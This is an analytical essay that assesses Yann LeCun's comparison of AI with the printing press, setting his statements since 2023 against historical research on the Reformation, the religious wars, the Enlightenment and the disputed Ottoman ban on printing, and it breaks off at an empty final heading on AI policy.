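# Yann LeCun's comparison of AI with the printing press

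## What LeCun said and what the argument claims

Since 2023 the computer scientist Yann LeCun has compared artificial intelligence with the printing press. He argues that printing brought Europe about two hundred years of religious conflict, but that hardly anyone now thinks its invention did more harm than good. He expects AI to cause upheaval too, but to do more good than harm, so he thinks governments should not restrict access to it. He has used this analogy to argue against a proposed pause in AI research and against limits on giving AI models away.

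LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He joined Meta in 2013, according to the World Economic Forum's profile *Yann LeCun*, and was its chief AI scientist when he first drew the comparison. He left at the end of 2025 to start AMI Labs, where he is executive chairman. Fortune (2025) reported that the company aims to build AI systems that understand physics and plan actions, rather than only predict the next word. Meta was giving its own models away in 2023, so LeCun was defending his employer's policy as well as his own opinion. In TIME's interview *Yann LeCun* (2023), he acknowledged that working at Meta coloured his views "to some extent". Still, he has continued to make the argument since he left.

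### The terms

LeCun credits printing with the Enlightenment and blames it for Europe's wars of religion. Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable metal type in Germany around 1450. The Reformation, in which Protestant churches broke from the Catholic Church, began there in 1517. In the wars of religion of the 16th and 17th centuries, Catholics and Protestants fought each other in much of Europe, usually over power as well as faith. The Enlightenment, a movement for reason, science and limits on the authority of churches and kings, took place in the late 17th and 18th centuries.

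In the comparison, "AI" mostly means large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to answer questions and write text or code. ChatGPT runs on one. LeCun explained how they work in a March 2024 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. During training, engineers hide words in a text and have a neural network predict them. Training produces a very long list of numbers, the model's parameters. In use, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. An open model, which LeCun usually calls "open source", is one whose parameters anyone may download, run and alter.

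### The statements in order

The earliest full version dates from 7 April 2023. The month before, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, had published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. LeCun and Andrew Ng, the founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.ai, replied in an online talk titled *Why the 6-month AI Pause is a Bad Idea* (2023). In remarks reported by VentureBeat, LeCun said that delaying research struck him as "a new wave of obscurantism". Obscurantism means deliberately keeping knowledge from people, and he still uses the word for restricting access to AI. In the same remarks, he accepted product regulation (rules on what companies sell or deploy) but opposed research regulation (rules on developing or releasing models), a position he has held since. In a post from about October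 2023, preserved in a dataset on the AI-sharing site Hugging Face, he also opposed any rules that would make open-source AI "illegal or difficult".

Later in the talk, LeCun used printing as an example of what happens when authorities fear a technology. According to *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, he recalled that the Catholic Church resisted the press, saying it would destroy society, and added, "And it did." People read the Bible, he said, the Protestant movement arose, and Europe had religious wars "for a couple of hundred years". But he also credited printing with the spread of the Enlightenment, science, rationalism and democracy, and even the creation of the United States, and judged that it "had overall a good effect". He said the Ottoman Empire stopped the press and became "an intellectual backwater". He concluded that AI would amplify human intelligence and might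 bring a new renaissance, and asked why anyone would want to stop that.

The transcript's maker used speech-recognition software and then edited heavily for readability, so the wording may not be exact. VentureBeat also attributes to LeCun a passage on the "tremendous value" of AI that Ng speaks in the transcript. These problems don't affect the passage on printing, since LeCun said much the same thing several times afterwards.

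He repeated the comparison in May 2023, in a debate with the historian Yuval Noah Harari in the French magazine Le Point, saying that printing "destroyed society in Europe" but also brought science and democracy. He was also making the case on the social network X, and Akpinar's essay *Artifical Intelligence, the Printing Press, and the Ottomans* gives a chronology of the posts. LeCun began in 2023 with the Church's attempt to ban printing and then moved on to the Ottomans. A month later he cited an article by economic historians on printing in the Ottoman Empire. In August he used the comparison to argue against calls to ban AI from content creation, and in November he agreed with the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI, who blamed the empire's decline mainly on its ban on printing.

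In the TIME interview of the same year, LeCun used the comparison more narrowly, to defend Meta's open release of its language model. TIME asked him about a Stanford researcher who had likened the release to handing out grenades in a grocery store. LeCun answered that the printing press had also let people "with nefarious intent" spread misinformation, but he said the benefits to society are "so overwhelming, you might want to live with those risks". He did not mention wars or the Bible, though he brought up the wars again in December 2023, when he spoke to Wired of "200 years of religious conflict".

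LeCun makes the comparison most fully in his interview with Lex Fridman, an American podcaster, who had asked what gave him hope for humanity. LeCun answers that people make mistakes because they lack intelligence or knowledge, so anything that makes people smarter does good. His examples are public education, books, the internet and even social networks, if they are run properly. He says AI assistants will do the same, because everyone will in effect manage a staff of helpers who may be smarter than they are. For him, the nearest event in history is the invention of printing. Books became cheap, so more people had a reason to learn to read, and "people became smarter". He credits this with the Enlightenment, science, democracy and the American and French revolutions, and says that without printing, Europeans might still live under feudal regimes.

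LeCun then describes the harm that followed. He says the new readers read the Bible first and saw that it might have a different interpretation from the one their priests gave, which split the Church and led to 200 years of conflict. Even so, he does not think "anyone today would say" that printing had an overall negative effect. He then gives the Ottoman ban on printing as a contrast, in a passage popular enough to circulate as a separate clip, *Why the Ottoman empire banned the printing press* (2024).

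People often summarise this argument as the claim that printing destabilised Europe, caused the religious wars and was worth it. That is a fair summary, though not in LeCun's words. He comes closest to it with "overall a good effect" in April 2023 and with the sentence about what anyone would say today.

LeCun was still using the comparison in 2026, after leaving Meta. In June he said at the Paris trade fair VivaTech that printing "made people smarter" and that generative AI does too (TechCentral.ie, *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*, 2026). In a speech at the United Nations, he likened limits on AI to limits on the 15th-century press (transcribed in Belshaw, *On the importance of Open Source AI*, 2026). The religious wars appear in neither the UN speech nor the press reports from Paris.

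### What changes from one version to the next

LeCun describes different harms in different versions of the comparison. With Ng and Fridman, the harm comes from ordinary people reading the Bible and drawing their own conclusions. In TIME, it comes from people who print falsehoods on purpose. A government might hope to punish liars without restricting everyone else's books, but it could hardly teach people to read and also prevent them from disagreeing about scripture. In the Bible version, therefore, the harm results from the benefit itself. Critics of open models mostly worry about malicious users, so only the TIME version directly addresses their concern.

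LeCun's claims about the benefits of printing have become stronger. In April 2023 he said that printing helped to spread the Enlightenment. By March 2024 he was saying that "there wouldn't be an enlightenment without the printing press". The earlier claim needs only evidence that Enlightenment writers reached their readers in print, which nobody disputes. The later one is much harder to support, because nobody has observed a Europe without printing.

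LeCun also changed his account of who opposed printing. In 2023 he described a Church and a sultan who feared for their authority. In 2024 he still mentioned the Church, but said it "had no choice", and he explained the Ottoman ban partly by the interests of the scribes who copied books by hand. If the sultan feared free thought, people who want to restrict AI resemble censors. They resemble workers or companies guarding a business if the scribes feared for their income, and LeCun went straight on to ask Fridman whose jobs a ban on AI would protect.

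LeCun draws different lessons from the comparison on different occasions. Against the open letter, he used it to argue that nobody should pause research, and in TIME, that Meta was right to release its models. With Fridman, he used it to argue that people should welcome machines smarter than themselves and should not ban AI to save jobs. In every version, he judges printing favourably and believes AI deserves the same verdict.

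### The argument in steps

LeCun has never set the argument out in order. Put together, his statements come to this:

1. Printing caused great conflict in Europe.
2. Its net benefit was still positive, where net benefit means the good a technology does minus the harm, summed over everyone it affects.
3. AI resembles printing in the respect that matters, because it spreads knowledge and makes people smarter.
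4. Societies that restricted printing fell behind.
5. So AI will be a net benefit.
6. So governments should not restrict access to it.

Step 1, the claim that printing helped cause religious wars, gives the precedent its force. If two centuries of religious conflict could not outweigh the benefits of printing, AI would have to do extraordinary damage to outweigh comparable gains. Step 1 also sets printing apart from the other scares LeCun listed for Fridman, such as the belief that train passengers would be unable to breathe above 50 kilometres an hour. Those fears were false, whereas the fear of printing, as he tells it, was correct, and printing was still a good thing. If printing had little to do with the wars, step 2 becomes easier to defend, but the precedent is weaker evidence of how much upheaval a society should accept. Historians can test step 1 by checking whether towns with early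 presses turned Protestant more often than similar towns without them, and by examining what else the princes were fighting about.

For step 2, LeCun relies on what people think today. This is weak evidence because people alive now inherited the science and democracy, while those killed in the wars lived centuries earlier. A better test would estimate how much of Europe's later growth, literacy and science came from printing, and how many of the deaths did, and compare the two. Even with perfect figures, how to weigh a death in the 17th century against a vaccine in the 20th would remain an ethical question.

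Step 3 is a claim about AI, so history can't settle it. LeCun has also meant two different things by it. Sometimes he compares AI to a book. In another post, from about October 2023, he took up the publisher Tim O'Reilly's remark that books are a "user interface to knowledge" and said that AI assistants would be a better one. At VivaTech, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he said that language models disseminate knowledge but don't generate it, although in the UN speech he allowed that they do invent new things in mathematics and programming. At other times he compares AI to a staff of clever employees who, unlike a book, carry out tasks and may surpass the person giving the orders. The book comparison is about the language models people already use, while the staff comparison depends on machines with memory, reasoning and planning, which LeCun told Fridman were "at least a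 decade" away. Experiments on whether people learn more or reason better with an AI assistant can test the book comparison, but evidence about the staff comparison has to come from what AI systems do when they act on their own and whether people can control them. LeCun conceded to TIME that anyone who believes in an existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future, will not see a trade-off here.

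Assessing step 4 requires comparative history to establish whether the Ottoman sultans banned printing, how strictly they enforced the ban, and whether the empire would have kept pace if it had had its own presses. Akpinar doubts that it would have, and suspects that LeCun has mistaken a correlation for a cause.

The inference to step 5 relies on a single precedent, so it is no stronger than the similarity in step 3. Someone could accept everything LeCun says about Gutenberg and still reject his forecast, because AI might cause kinds of harm that books cannot.

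Step 6 needs a premise that LeCun tends to leave unstated, which is that restricting research and open models would do more harm than it prevents. A technology can be a net benefit and still do better under rules. LeCun gave an example himself in the talk with Ng, where he described how brakes, seat belts and traffic signals made cars safer over time. He also said there that the task with any new technology is to get the most good and the least harm out of it, which "doesn't necessarily go through stopping it". Few would dispute that, and it allows many rules short of a ban. His stronger position, that governments should leave research and open models alone, depends on the unstated premise. The history of printing gives him one main example of restriction doing such harm, the Ottoman Empire.

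## Did printing cause the religious wars and the Enlightenment?

LeCun's first two steps are that printing caused great conflict in Europe and that its benefits were greater still. For step 1 to hold, printing must have helped Protestantism to spread, and the spread of Protestantism must have led to war. Economists have tested the link from printing to Protestantism across hundreds of cities. Whether Protestantism led to war has to be judged from what historians know about the wars.

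### From the press to the Reformation

Martin Luther, a professor at Wittenberg in eastern Germany, published his Ninety-five Theses against abuses in the Church in 1517. By 1520 his works had sold more than 300,000 copies, according to *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin 2012). A typical Reformation pamphlet was about eight pages long, cheap and easy to hide. Most people couldn't read, so preachers and literate neighbours read the pamphlets aloud, and pedlars sold sheets with caricatures of the pope.

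Luther's German New Testament came out only in 1522, when the Reformation was well under way. In many towns the council or the local prince decided whether to adopt it, sometimes partly because they wanted the Church's property. This differs from LeCun's story, in which ordinary people read the Bible and disagreed with their priests.

First Things' *The Typographical Reformation* recounts that Luther called printing God's "highest and ultimate gift of grace", and that many Protestants agreed. But towns with presses were often large, rich and well educated, and might have turned Protestant anyway. The historians Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin thought highly of printing, but they called the idea that it had caused the Reformation "ridiculous".

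A simple count seems to support them. Rubin collected data on 756 cities in western and central Europe, 178 of which had a press by 1500. By 1600, 30 per cent of the cities with early presses were Protestant, against 35 per cent of the others. However, printers liked to settle where bishops and universities bought books, and bishops' cities tended to stay Catholic. When Rubin allowed for this, and for population, trade, political status and location, cities with a press were 9 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1560 and 11 points more likely in 1600. He found no difference for 1530, which is odd because pamphlets should have mattered most in the first years.

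Rubin suspected that something he couldn't measure, such as how many people could read before printing arrived, was hiding the effect. So he used each city's distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg had his workshop. The recipe for casting metal type was a trade secret, and the men who knew it spread out from Mainz, so cities nearby were more likely to get a press early. Rubin assumed that distance from Mainz had no other influence on a city's religion. He predicted each city's chance of having a press from its distance and other characteristics, and found that cities with a higher predicted chance turned Protestant more often. By this method, a press made a city 52.1 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1530, 43.6 points in 1560 and 28.7 points in 1600. In the published version, Rubin (2014) puts the effect by 1600 at 29 points or more.

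These estimates are based on 200 to 361 cities, because Rubin had to drop regions such as Italy and England, where every city had the same religion. The figure for 1600 is also fragile, since the effect for that year disappeared when he tried a different statistical method in the 2012 version.

Zhao (2023), in *Rethinking "Distance From"*, doubts the use of distance altogether. Printing had reached more than 120 cities by 1480, so Zhao sees no reason why distance from Mainz should still have decided which cities had a press in 1500. Zhao also simulated something spreading from one place while a researcher measured distance from another, irrelevant place. The irrelevant distance was statistically significant 94 per cent of the time. Zhao found the same problem in real data on the Reformation. Economists had used distance from Wittenberg to predict which cities turned Protestant, but distance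 from 24 of 25 other places, including Rome, also predicted it.

This criticism weakens Rubin's percentages more than the link between printing and the Reformation, because comparing cities can only measure the effect of having a local press. Luther said that his theses "almost raced through all of Germany" in a fortnight. Zhao found that when printers near Wittenberg and printers more than 400 kilometres away issued the same Luther pamphlet, they usually did so within the same year. If print reached almost everyone that fast, it could have been vital to the Reformation even if it hardly mattered which towns had presses.

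Other research also supports the link, at least for Germany. In *A Time to Print, a Time to Reform*, the economists Boerner, Rubin and Severgnini looked at towns with public mechanical clocks, because building and repairing clocks took skills similar to those needed for presses. These towns were 34 to 40 percentage points more likely to have a press by 1500, and the economists concluded that presses helped Protestantism spread. The historians Pettegree and Hall, in *Reformation and the Book*, consider print crucial to Luther's early success but question whether the German pattern holds for other countries.

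### From the Reformation to war

Rubin measured which cities turned Protestant, and a city could do that without going to war. Printing also did not reliably produce Protestants. *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar, 2011) counts 56 cities with presses by 1500 in what is now Italy and 40 in what is now Germany, yet Italy stayed Catholic and had no war of religion on the German scale. England had presses in three cities and turned Protestant largely because Henry VIII broke with the pope. Religious war could also happen without printing. The Church burned the Bohemian preacher Jan Hus in 1415, and his followers were fighting Catholic armies by 1420, three decades before Gutenberg's press.

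Printing may still have made such wars more likely or harder to stop, but politics also played a large part. Turning Protestant was risky for a German prince because the emperor was Catholic and the law was unclear. In *Adopting a New Religion*, Cantoni (2011) argues that rulers were more likely to succeed if powerful neighbours had already committed to Protestantism, and finds that the pattern of conversions fits this.

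The French wars of 1562 to 1598 followed the death of King Henry II, whose young sons inherited the throne while rival noble families, some Catholic and some Protestant, competed to control them. The revolt against Spanish rule in the Netherlands was about taxes and local self-government as well as faith, and Rubin describes its leader, William of Orange, as having co-opted the new religion. The Thirty Years' War began in 1618 with a Protestant revolt in Bohemia. But Catholic France paid Lutheran Sweden to fight the Catholic Habsburgs, the family that ruled Austria and Spain, and joined the war against them in 1635.

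Historians still disagree about how much religion contributed to the wars. It mattered to many of the people who fought, and it made compromise harder. But European dynasties also fought each other before Luther and after 1648. The Reformation can therefore be blamed for only some of the killing, and printing for only part of that.

By common estimates, the French Wars of Religion killed two to four million people and the Thirty Years' War killed roughly four and a half to eight million. Most died of disease and hunger. The total is six and a half to twelve million, not counting the Netherlands or the British Isles. Historians have no agreed way to decide what share of those deaths to blame on printing.

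LeCun's "200 years" is too long for the wars as historians usually date them. The emperor Charles V attacked Germany's Protestant princes in 1546, and the Peace of Westphalia ended the Thirty Years' War about a century later, in 1648. Counting from Luther's theses gives 131 years. To reach 200, LeCun would have to start with Gutenberg, before there were Protestants, or include late outbreaks such as the Protestant revolt in southern France that began in 1702. His phrase in Wired, "200 years of religious conflict", is defensible if conflict includes persecution and unrest, but his April 2023 claim that Europe had religious wars for a couple of hundred years is an exaggeration.

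### The Church and the press

LeCun has also said that the Catholic Church "hated" printing. This is wrong for the first decades of printing, and the editors of Wired added a note correcting him. Rubin describes the Church as one of the printers' biggest early customers. It ordered prayer books, papal decrees and propaganda for a crusade against the Turks, and some monasteries invited printers in. It also had indulgences printed, which were certificates that promised a reduced punishment for sins, often in return for money. Luther attacked indulgences in his theses and later used printing against the Church. Dittmar quotes a historian of Gutenberg who says that until 1500 the trade was "free to develop without regulation" by governments or the Church.

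The Church introduced controls on printing later. In 1515 Pope Leo X ordered printers to get Church approval before publishing a book. Rome issued its first Index of Forbidden Books in 1559 and kept the list until 1966. Both measures dealt with what people printed, and the Church kept using presses for its own books. LeCun's 2024 version, in which the Church "had no choice", is nearer the truth, since Rubin also thinks the Church would have struggled to suppress printing even if it had wanted to.

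### The witch trials

LeCun leaves out the European witch hunts, which are more directly connected to a printed book than the religious wars are. Between about 1450 and 1750, European authorities prosecuted roughly 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about half of them. Harari, LeCun's opponent in the Le Point debate, discusses the witch hunts in his book *Nexus* (2024). *Information has no essential link to truth* (Wink, 2025) summarises his argument that printing contributed to the Scientific Revolution but also to an explosion of witch hunts. Harari's example is the *Malleus Maleficarum* (*Hammer of Witches*), a manual from the 1480s that taught judges how to find, question and convict witches. It sold far more copies than the 1543 book in which Copernicus argued that the Earth goes round the Sun.

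The geography of the trials fits Harari's argument. Printers in nine cities issued 28 editions of the manual up to 1650. Across 553 central European cities, courts were more likely to begin trying witches after an edition had recently come out nearby, or after neighbouring towns had held trials. This doesn't prove that the book caused the trials, because printers had good reason to reprint it where trials were creating demand. They issued no new editions between 1520 and 1574, and the worst persecution came after the first wave of printing. Bad harvests, weak courts and religious rivalry probably contributed too.

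About 45,000 executions add little to a total already in the millions. They are a bigger problem for LeCun's argument that printing did good because cheap books made people smarter. The manual's readers were educated judges and clergymen, and it taught them falsehoods.

### Growth, science and the Enlightenment

The best figures on the benefits of printing concern the growth of cities. Dittmar used population as a stand-in for prosperity, since nobody has income figures for most cities of the period. He studied 495 cities, 135 of which had presses by 1500, and adjusted for ports, universities, political institutions and other advantages. Between 1500 and 1600, the cities with presses grew about 20 percentage points more than similar cities without them. They had not grown significantly more in the century before.

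Dittmar then used distance from Mainz in the same way as Rubin, on 410 cities, and the estimate rose to 78 points. Depending on the method, printing would account for 18 to 68 per cent of European city growth in that century. Zhao's criticism applies here as well, though Dittmar replaced Mainz with Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg in turn as a check, and none produced a significant effect.

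Even the lower estimate is large, but city growth is an imperfect measure of what Europe gained. More people died in early modern cities than were born there, so printing cities grew by drawing people away from other places. Economists have found no clear effect of printing on productivity across whole economies. The gains also went mostly to ports, where merchants could profit from printed textbooks on arithmetic and bookkeeping. Those books have little to do with the Enlightenment, which neither Dittmar nor Rubin measured.

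Printing cities did not outgrow other cities everywhere. In Germany they grew more slowly between 1500 and 1800, and Dittmar links their weak growth in the 1600s to the Thirty Years' War, which emptied flourishing towns and cut the output of German presses by about 80 per cent. He suggests that the war cancelled out whatever advantage printing had given the Protestant cities. He does not treat the war as unrelated to printing, because print had helped to spread the Reformation. This is the closest the research comes to weighing printing's harm against its benefit, and in Germany, where printing began, the benefit did not outweigh the harm within that period.

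LeCun has to rely on historians of the book for his claim about science and the Enlightenment, and Elizabeth Eisenstein made the fullest case for it in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979). Scribes introduced new errors each time they copied a text, whereas a printer could issue hundreds of nearly identical copies and correct the mistakes in the next edition. Astronomers in different countries could then compare the same tables and build on each other's corrections. Scholars could also own books that their predecessors would have had to travel to see, and so combine ideas from texts that had rarely been in the same place.

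Adrian Johns disputed much of this in *The Nature of the Book* (1998). He argued that early printed books were often unreliable because rival printers pirated them and altered the text, so readers had good reason to wonder whether a book contained what its author wrote. In his account, print became trustworthy only because booksellers' guilds policed the trade and bodies such as the Royal Society in London vouched for what they published. Eisenstein and Johns both think that print mattered, but in Johns's view much of the credit LeCun gives to the press belongs to institutions that supervised it.

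East Asian history offers some support for Johns. Printers there used movable type centuries before Gutenberg, and no Enlightenment followed, though scripts with thousands of characters made the technique less useful. According to Modern Reformation's *Inky Reformation*, some scholars now deny that print alone created modern culture or the Scientific Revolution, though they still consider it important.

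The writer Bill Benzon (2023) goes further in *Stop it! The printing press did not create the Enlightenment*. He posted it on 2 April, five days before LeCun's talk with Ng. He was answering the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, the biographer Walter Isaacson and the economist Tyler Cowen rather than LeCun, though Cowen had just made almost the same argument as LeCun, wars of religion included. Benzon objects that a press can spread thoughts but can't produce them. He traces the Enlightenment to calculation with Arabic numerals, which Europeans took up in the early 13th century. Anyone who follows the steps of a calculation correctly gets the same answer, and Benzon thinks this helped people to imagine nature as a machine running on fixed rules that anyone could check.

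LeCun's strongest claim is that there would have been no Enlightenment without printing. Benzon is right that presses don't have ideas, but the claim could be true even if all the Enlightenment's ideas came from somewhere else, and Benzon accepts that spreading ideas played a part in innovation. The more modest claim, that printing helped the Enlightenment along, is easy to believe. The price of books fell by about two thirds between 1450 and 1500, and Rubin cites research linking cheaper books to the later rise of literacy in Britain, the Netherlands, Germany and Sweden.

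The good and the harm are also hard to separate. John Locke and Voltaire argued for religious toleration with the wars of religion in mind, so part of the Enlightenment was a response to the damage LeCun describes in step 1. To calculate printing's net benefit, someone would have to decide whether to credit the press with that response and how much of the wars to blame on it. No study has attempted this. The evidence that printing helped the Reformation is good, especially for Germany, but the evidence that it caused the wars or made the Enlightenment possible is much weaker. Step 2 therefore remains a judgement, though a reasonable one that most people today would probably share.

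## The Ottoman ban and the case against restricting AI

Step 4, the claim that societies which restricted printing fell behind, rests on the example of the Ottoman Empire, which ruled Turkey, the Balkans and much of the Arab world. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, LeCun said the empire banned the printing press for 200 years, but only for Arabic, and that people could still print in Latin or Hebrew. (Ottomans wrote Turkish in Arabic letters, so a ban on the script would have covered both languages.) He had assumed the sultans wanted to protect religious dogma and their own power. Then Omar Al Olama, the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI, told him they were also protecting the calligraphers, a corporation of scribes too powerful to put out of business.

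Al Olama told the story at a Fortune conference in Abu Dhabi in November 2023. In his version, reported by Hetzner (2023) in *World’s first AI minister likens risk of overregulation to calligraphers*, calligraphers begged the sultan to save their jobs and religious scholars warned of fake Qurans. The sultan's advisers, unsure what printing would do, proposed to "ban it, see what happens to other societies, and then reconsider". Al Olama compared these worries to current fears about AI: job losses, misinformation and the unknown.

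Both men take the ban for granted, but several historians doubt that it ever existed.

### The missing decrees

The usual story is that Sultan Bayezid II outlawed printing in 1483 or 1485, and that his son Selim I renewed the order in 1515, on pain of death. Nobody has found the text of either order. Schwartz (2017), in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, treats the ban as a rumour that began in Europe, spread to Ottoman writers in the 19th century and became standard history in the 20th. Ann Blair, a historian who taught Schwartz, retraces the search in a *contribution to the MEBB session in tribute to Kathryn Schwartz* (2023), and explains that the citations led back no further than a French book of 1584 by André Thevet. Thevet had travelled in the Near East but knew no Arabic, and he offered no evidence. He was also unreliable on other subjects, and after he published an account of his voyage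 to Brazil, the man who had actually written it sued him.

The lack of a surviving text is weak evidence that there was no ban, because the Ottoman archives hold no edicts from before 1553 and a real decree could have been lost with the rest. Better evidence comes from Count Luigi Ferdinando Marsigli, who lived among Ottoman soldiers as a prisoner of war in the late 17th century and spoke their language. He agreed that the Turks did not print their books, but said this was "not, as is commonly believed, because they are prohibited to print".

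Schwartz found two sultans' decrees about printing, and neither banned it. In 1588 Murad III ordered his officials to protect two European merchants who were importing books printed in Arabic, after local Muslims had seized their stock. In 1727 Ahmed III authorised the first press in Istanbul to print in Turkish.

The Ottomans probably still restricted some printing. In *The Müteferrika Press*, Sabev (2025) finds no trace of the early decrees in the archives but collects reports of a narrower rule. The French naturalist Pierre Belon, in Istanbul in the 1540s, wrote that the city's Jewish printers were not allowed to use Arabic type. In 1634 a Jewish book collector who planned to print there decided to set his Arabic text in Hebrew letters "because the Turks do not want it" in Arabic ones. In an essay quoted at length in Languagehat's *Did the Ottomans Ban Print?*, the historian of invention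 Anton Howes concludes that nearly all the evidence of suppression concerns non-Muslims. He suggests that officials feared unbelievers would profane Islamic texts, and later distrusted the motives of Europeans trying to sell them books. The rule had lapsed or had gaps by 1706, when Christians in Aleppo began printing in Arabic type.

So LeCun is right that the restrictions applied only to Arabic script. Jewish refugees from Spain printed a Hebrew law book in Istanbul in 1493, and Armenians had a press there by 1567. But a rule against Christians and Jews printing in Arabic type would not explain why Muslims didn't set up their own presses.

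People have long used the Ottoman ban on printing to support their arguments. According to Blair, Europeans cited it as proof of Eastern inferiority, while Ottoman historians of the 19th century used the story of printing to argue that a modern state had to limit the influence of religion. LeCun and Al Olama now use the ban to argue against restricting AI.

### Why a ruler might block the press

In 2023 LeCun cited an article on Ottoman printing, *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, that offers a more careful version of his argument. Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010) doubt that the decree of 1485 is authentic, but they think that a severe restriction existed. They point to the permit of 1727, which promised that printing would be "unveiled like a bride" and never hidden again. They ask why a ruler would turn down a technology that makes his subjects richer and so gives him more to tax.

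Their answer is that a ruler's income depends on two things: how much his subjects produce and what share of it he can collect. The share is larger when people think his rule is legitimate, because they evade less and he spends less on forcing them to pay. In the model, θ measures how fully a society uses a new technology. It runs from 1, which means no use at all, to θ*, the most productive use. Output rises in proportion to θ, while the share the ruler collects changes by a factor of e^(γθ). His revenue is therefore

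R(θ) = β₀S₀ × θ × e^(γθ),

where S₀ is output without the technology and β₀ is the starting tax share. The number γ (gamma) is positive if the technology strengthens the ruler's legitimacy and negative if it weakens it.

Suppose full use of the press would triple output, so θ* is 3. If γ is −0.2, the ruler loses a little legitimacy but gains more from the extra output, so he allows printing without limits. If γ is −0.5, his revenue (in units of β₀S₀) is 0.61 with no printing, 0.74 at θ = 2 and 0.67 at full use, so he permits some uses and forbids others. If γ is −1 or lower, any printing reduces his revenue, so he bans it.

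Coşgel and colleagues argue that γ was strongly negative for the sultans. Muslim scholars taught by word of mouth, and their support helped persuade people to obey the sultan and pay taxes. Cheap books would have let people learn without them. In western Europe, kings had come to depend less on the Church by the 13th century, and universities had already ended its monopoly on making books, so printing was less of a threat to rulers. The model also explains why the Ottomans adopted guns quickly, since guns strengthened the army that kept the sultan in power. It can also explain a ban on a script, because an official can recognise forbidden letters without reading the book. By the 18th century, the sultans relied more on local notables, so they could risk letting Muslims print.

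This explanation is elegant, but the economists infer γ from what they know of the scholars' role rather than measuring it. The explanation also fits LeCun's original view of the ban better than the one he took from Al Olama. Coşgel and colleagues say that a ruler who seems to be protecting an interest group may really be protecting his own legitimacy. The evidence that scribes blocked printing is thin. Istanbul Tarihi's *The Printing Presses of Istanbul (1453-1839)* mentions an account of a 17th-century attempt to start a press, which failed after religious scholars warned that scribes would suffer, but adds that nobody can verify the account. In Paris, by contrast, a scribes' guild delayed printing for about 20 years.

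Başaran (2023), in *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition*, shows that religious scholars edited books for the state press in the early 19th century and that calligraphers helped make its pages attractive to people used to manuscripts. This makes it harder to believe that these groups opposed printing on principle, though it doesn't refute the model, which allows attitudes to change as the sultan finds other supporters.

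### The first Turkish press

If a ban had been holding back a public eager for printed books, sales should probably have been strong once the sultan allowed them in 1727.

Ibrahim Müteferrika, a convert to Islam from Transylvania, and his partner Said Efendi had petitioned Ahmed III with a treatise on the benefits of printing. The empire's chief religious authority ruled in their favour, and officials appointed three judges and the head of a dervish lodge to check the texts. Müteferrika's first book, an Arabic–Turkish dictionary, came out in 1729 in 500 copies. By 1742 he had printed 17 works, mostly on history, geography and language, with 12,500 copies in total.

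Many of them didn't sell. Sabev found the inventory of Müteferrika's property, drawn up in 1747 after his death, which lists the copies he still had. The figures for three of his books, including incomplete copies, are as follows:

| Book | Published | Copies printed | Left in 1747 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cihannüma*, a world geography | 1732 | 500 | 249 |
| Chronological tables of world history | 1733 | 500 | 226 |
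| Naima's history of the Ottoman state | 1734 | 500 | 112 |

High prices only partly explain the poor sales. Naima's history sold almost four-fifths of its copies at about 20 piasters, while the tables sold little more than half of theirs at no more than 5. The geography sold only half its copies in 15 years, although scholars admired its maps and its price had fallen by about half.

Müteferrika's successors did worse than he had. Two former judges took over the press, reprinted the dictionary and gave up. An official revived the press in the 1780s, lost money on his first books, and then would print only if the state paid. Ayalon, in *The Arabic Print Revolution*, dates the real beginning of Turkish and Arabic printing in the empire to the 19th century, long after printing had become legal.

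Weak demand therefore explains a good deal. Historians usually put Ottoman literacy at only 2 or 3 per cent as late as 1800, although nobody has measured it reliably. Arabic letters also change shape according to their neighbours, so printers needed far more type. Howes describes an early Ottoman press whose type case was 18 feet wide and had about 900 compartments, while a European case was three feet wide and had about 150. Readers who could afford books often preferred manuscripts. In the 1670s, the French scholar Antoine Galland knew a bookseller in Istanbul who sold handwritten copies of Avicenna's *Canon of Medicine* but could not sell a printed one, even at a much lower price. The Medici press in Rome, which had printed it, had hundreds of copies left over.

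The test is imperfect, though. The ruling that permitted the press excluded books on Islamic law, theology, the sayings of the Prophet and the interpretation of the Quran. Müteferrika therefore could not print the books that probably had the most buyers, and the state did not allow Muslims to print the Quran itself until the second half of the 19th century. Imported books like the *Canon* had the disadvantage of coming from Christians. Literacy might also have been higher if printing had started earlier, as both LeCun and Coşgel and colleagues argue. So low demand in 1729 may partly have resulted from two centuries without presses, whatever the reason for their absence.

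The sales show that a sultan's order was not the only thing that kept Ottoman readers from printed books.

### Printing and Ottoman decline

LeCun's argument also depends on the claim that the lack of printing made the empire fall behind, but the dates fit this claim poorly. Selim I conquered Syria and Egypt within two years of his supposed decree of 1515. His son Suleiman took much of Hungary and besieged Vienna in 1529. The Ottomans were still gaining territory in 1669, when they completed the conquest of Crete. They lost most of their land in Europe in the 19th and early 20th centuries, when Muslims could print freely by earlier standards and Istanbul came to have more than 50 major presses. Military power depends on many things besides books, and the Ottomans had been quick to adopt firearms.

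LeCun's phrase "an intellectual backwater" is about ideas rather than armies, and he has a better case there. Broadstreet's *Ottoman Governance and Development* presents a study that links centuries of Ottoman rule in central and eastern Europe to lower levels of education, and treats the slow spread of printing as a key part of the reason. But in its account, the press was necessary for mass literacy but not sufficient. Schools, incomes and the language of the books also mattered. Istanbul was a leading centre of Hebrew printing, with about 800 titles by the 19th century, partly because its Hebrew printers could sell to Jews throughout Europe and the Mediterranean, while printers of Turkish books had to find buyers inside the empire.

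The Ottoman case therefore supports a modest form of step 4. A society that prints little for several centuries probably ends up with less literacy and learning. The case is weak evidence that a ban caused the delay, and weaker evidence that the delay caused the empire's decline. Even if the ban were proven, it would be only one case, in which a government kept most of its people from using a technology at all.

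### The argument in AI policy

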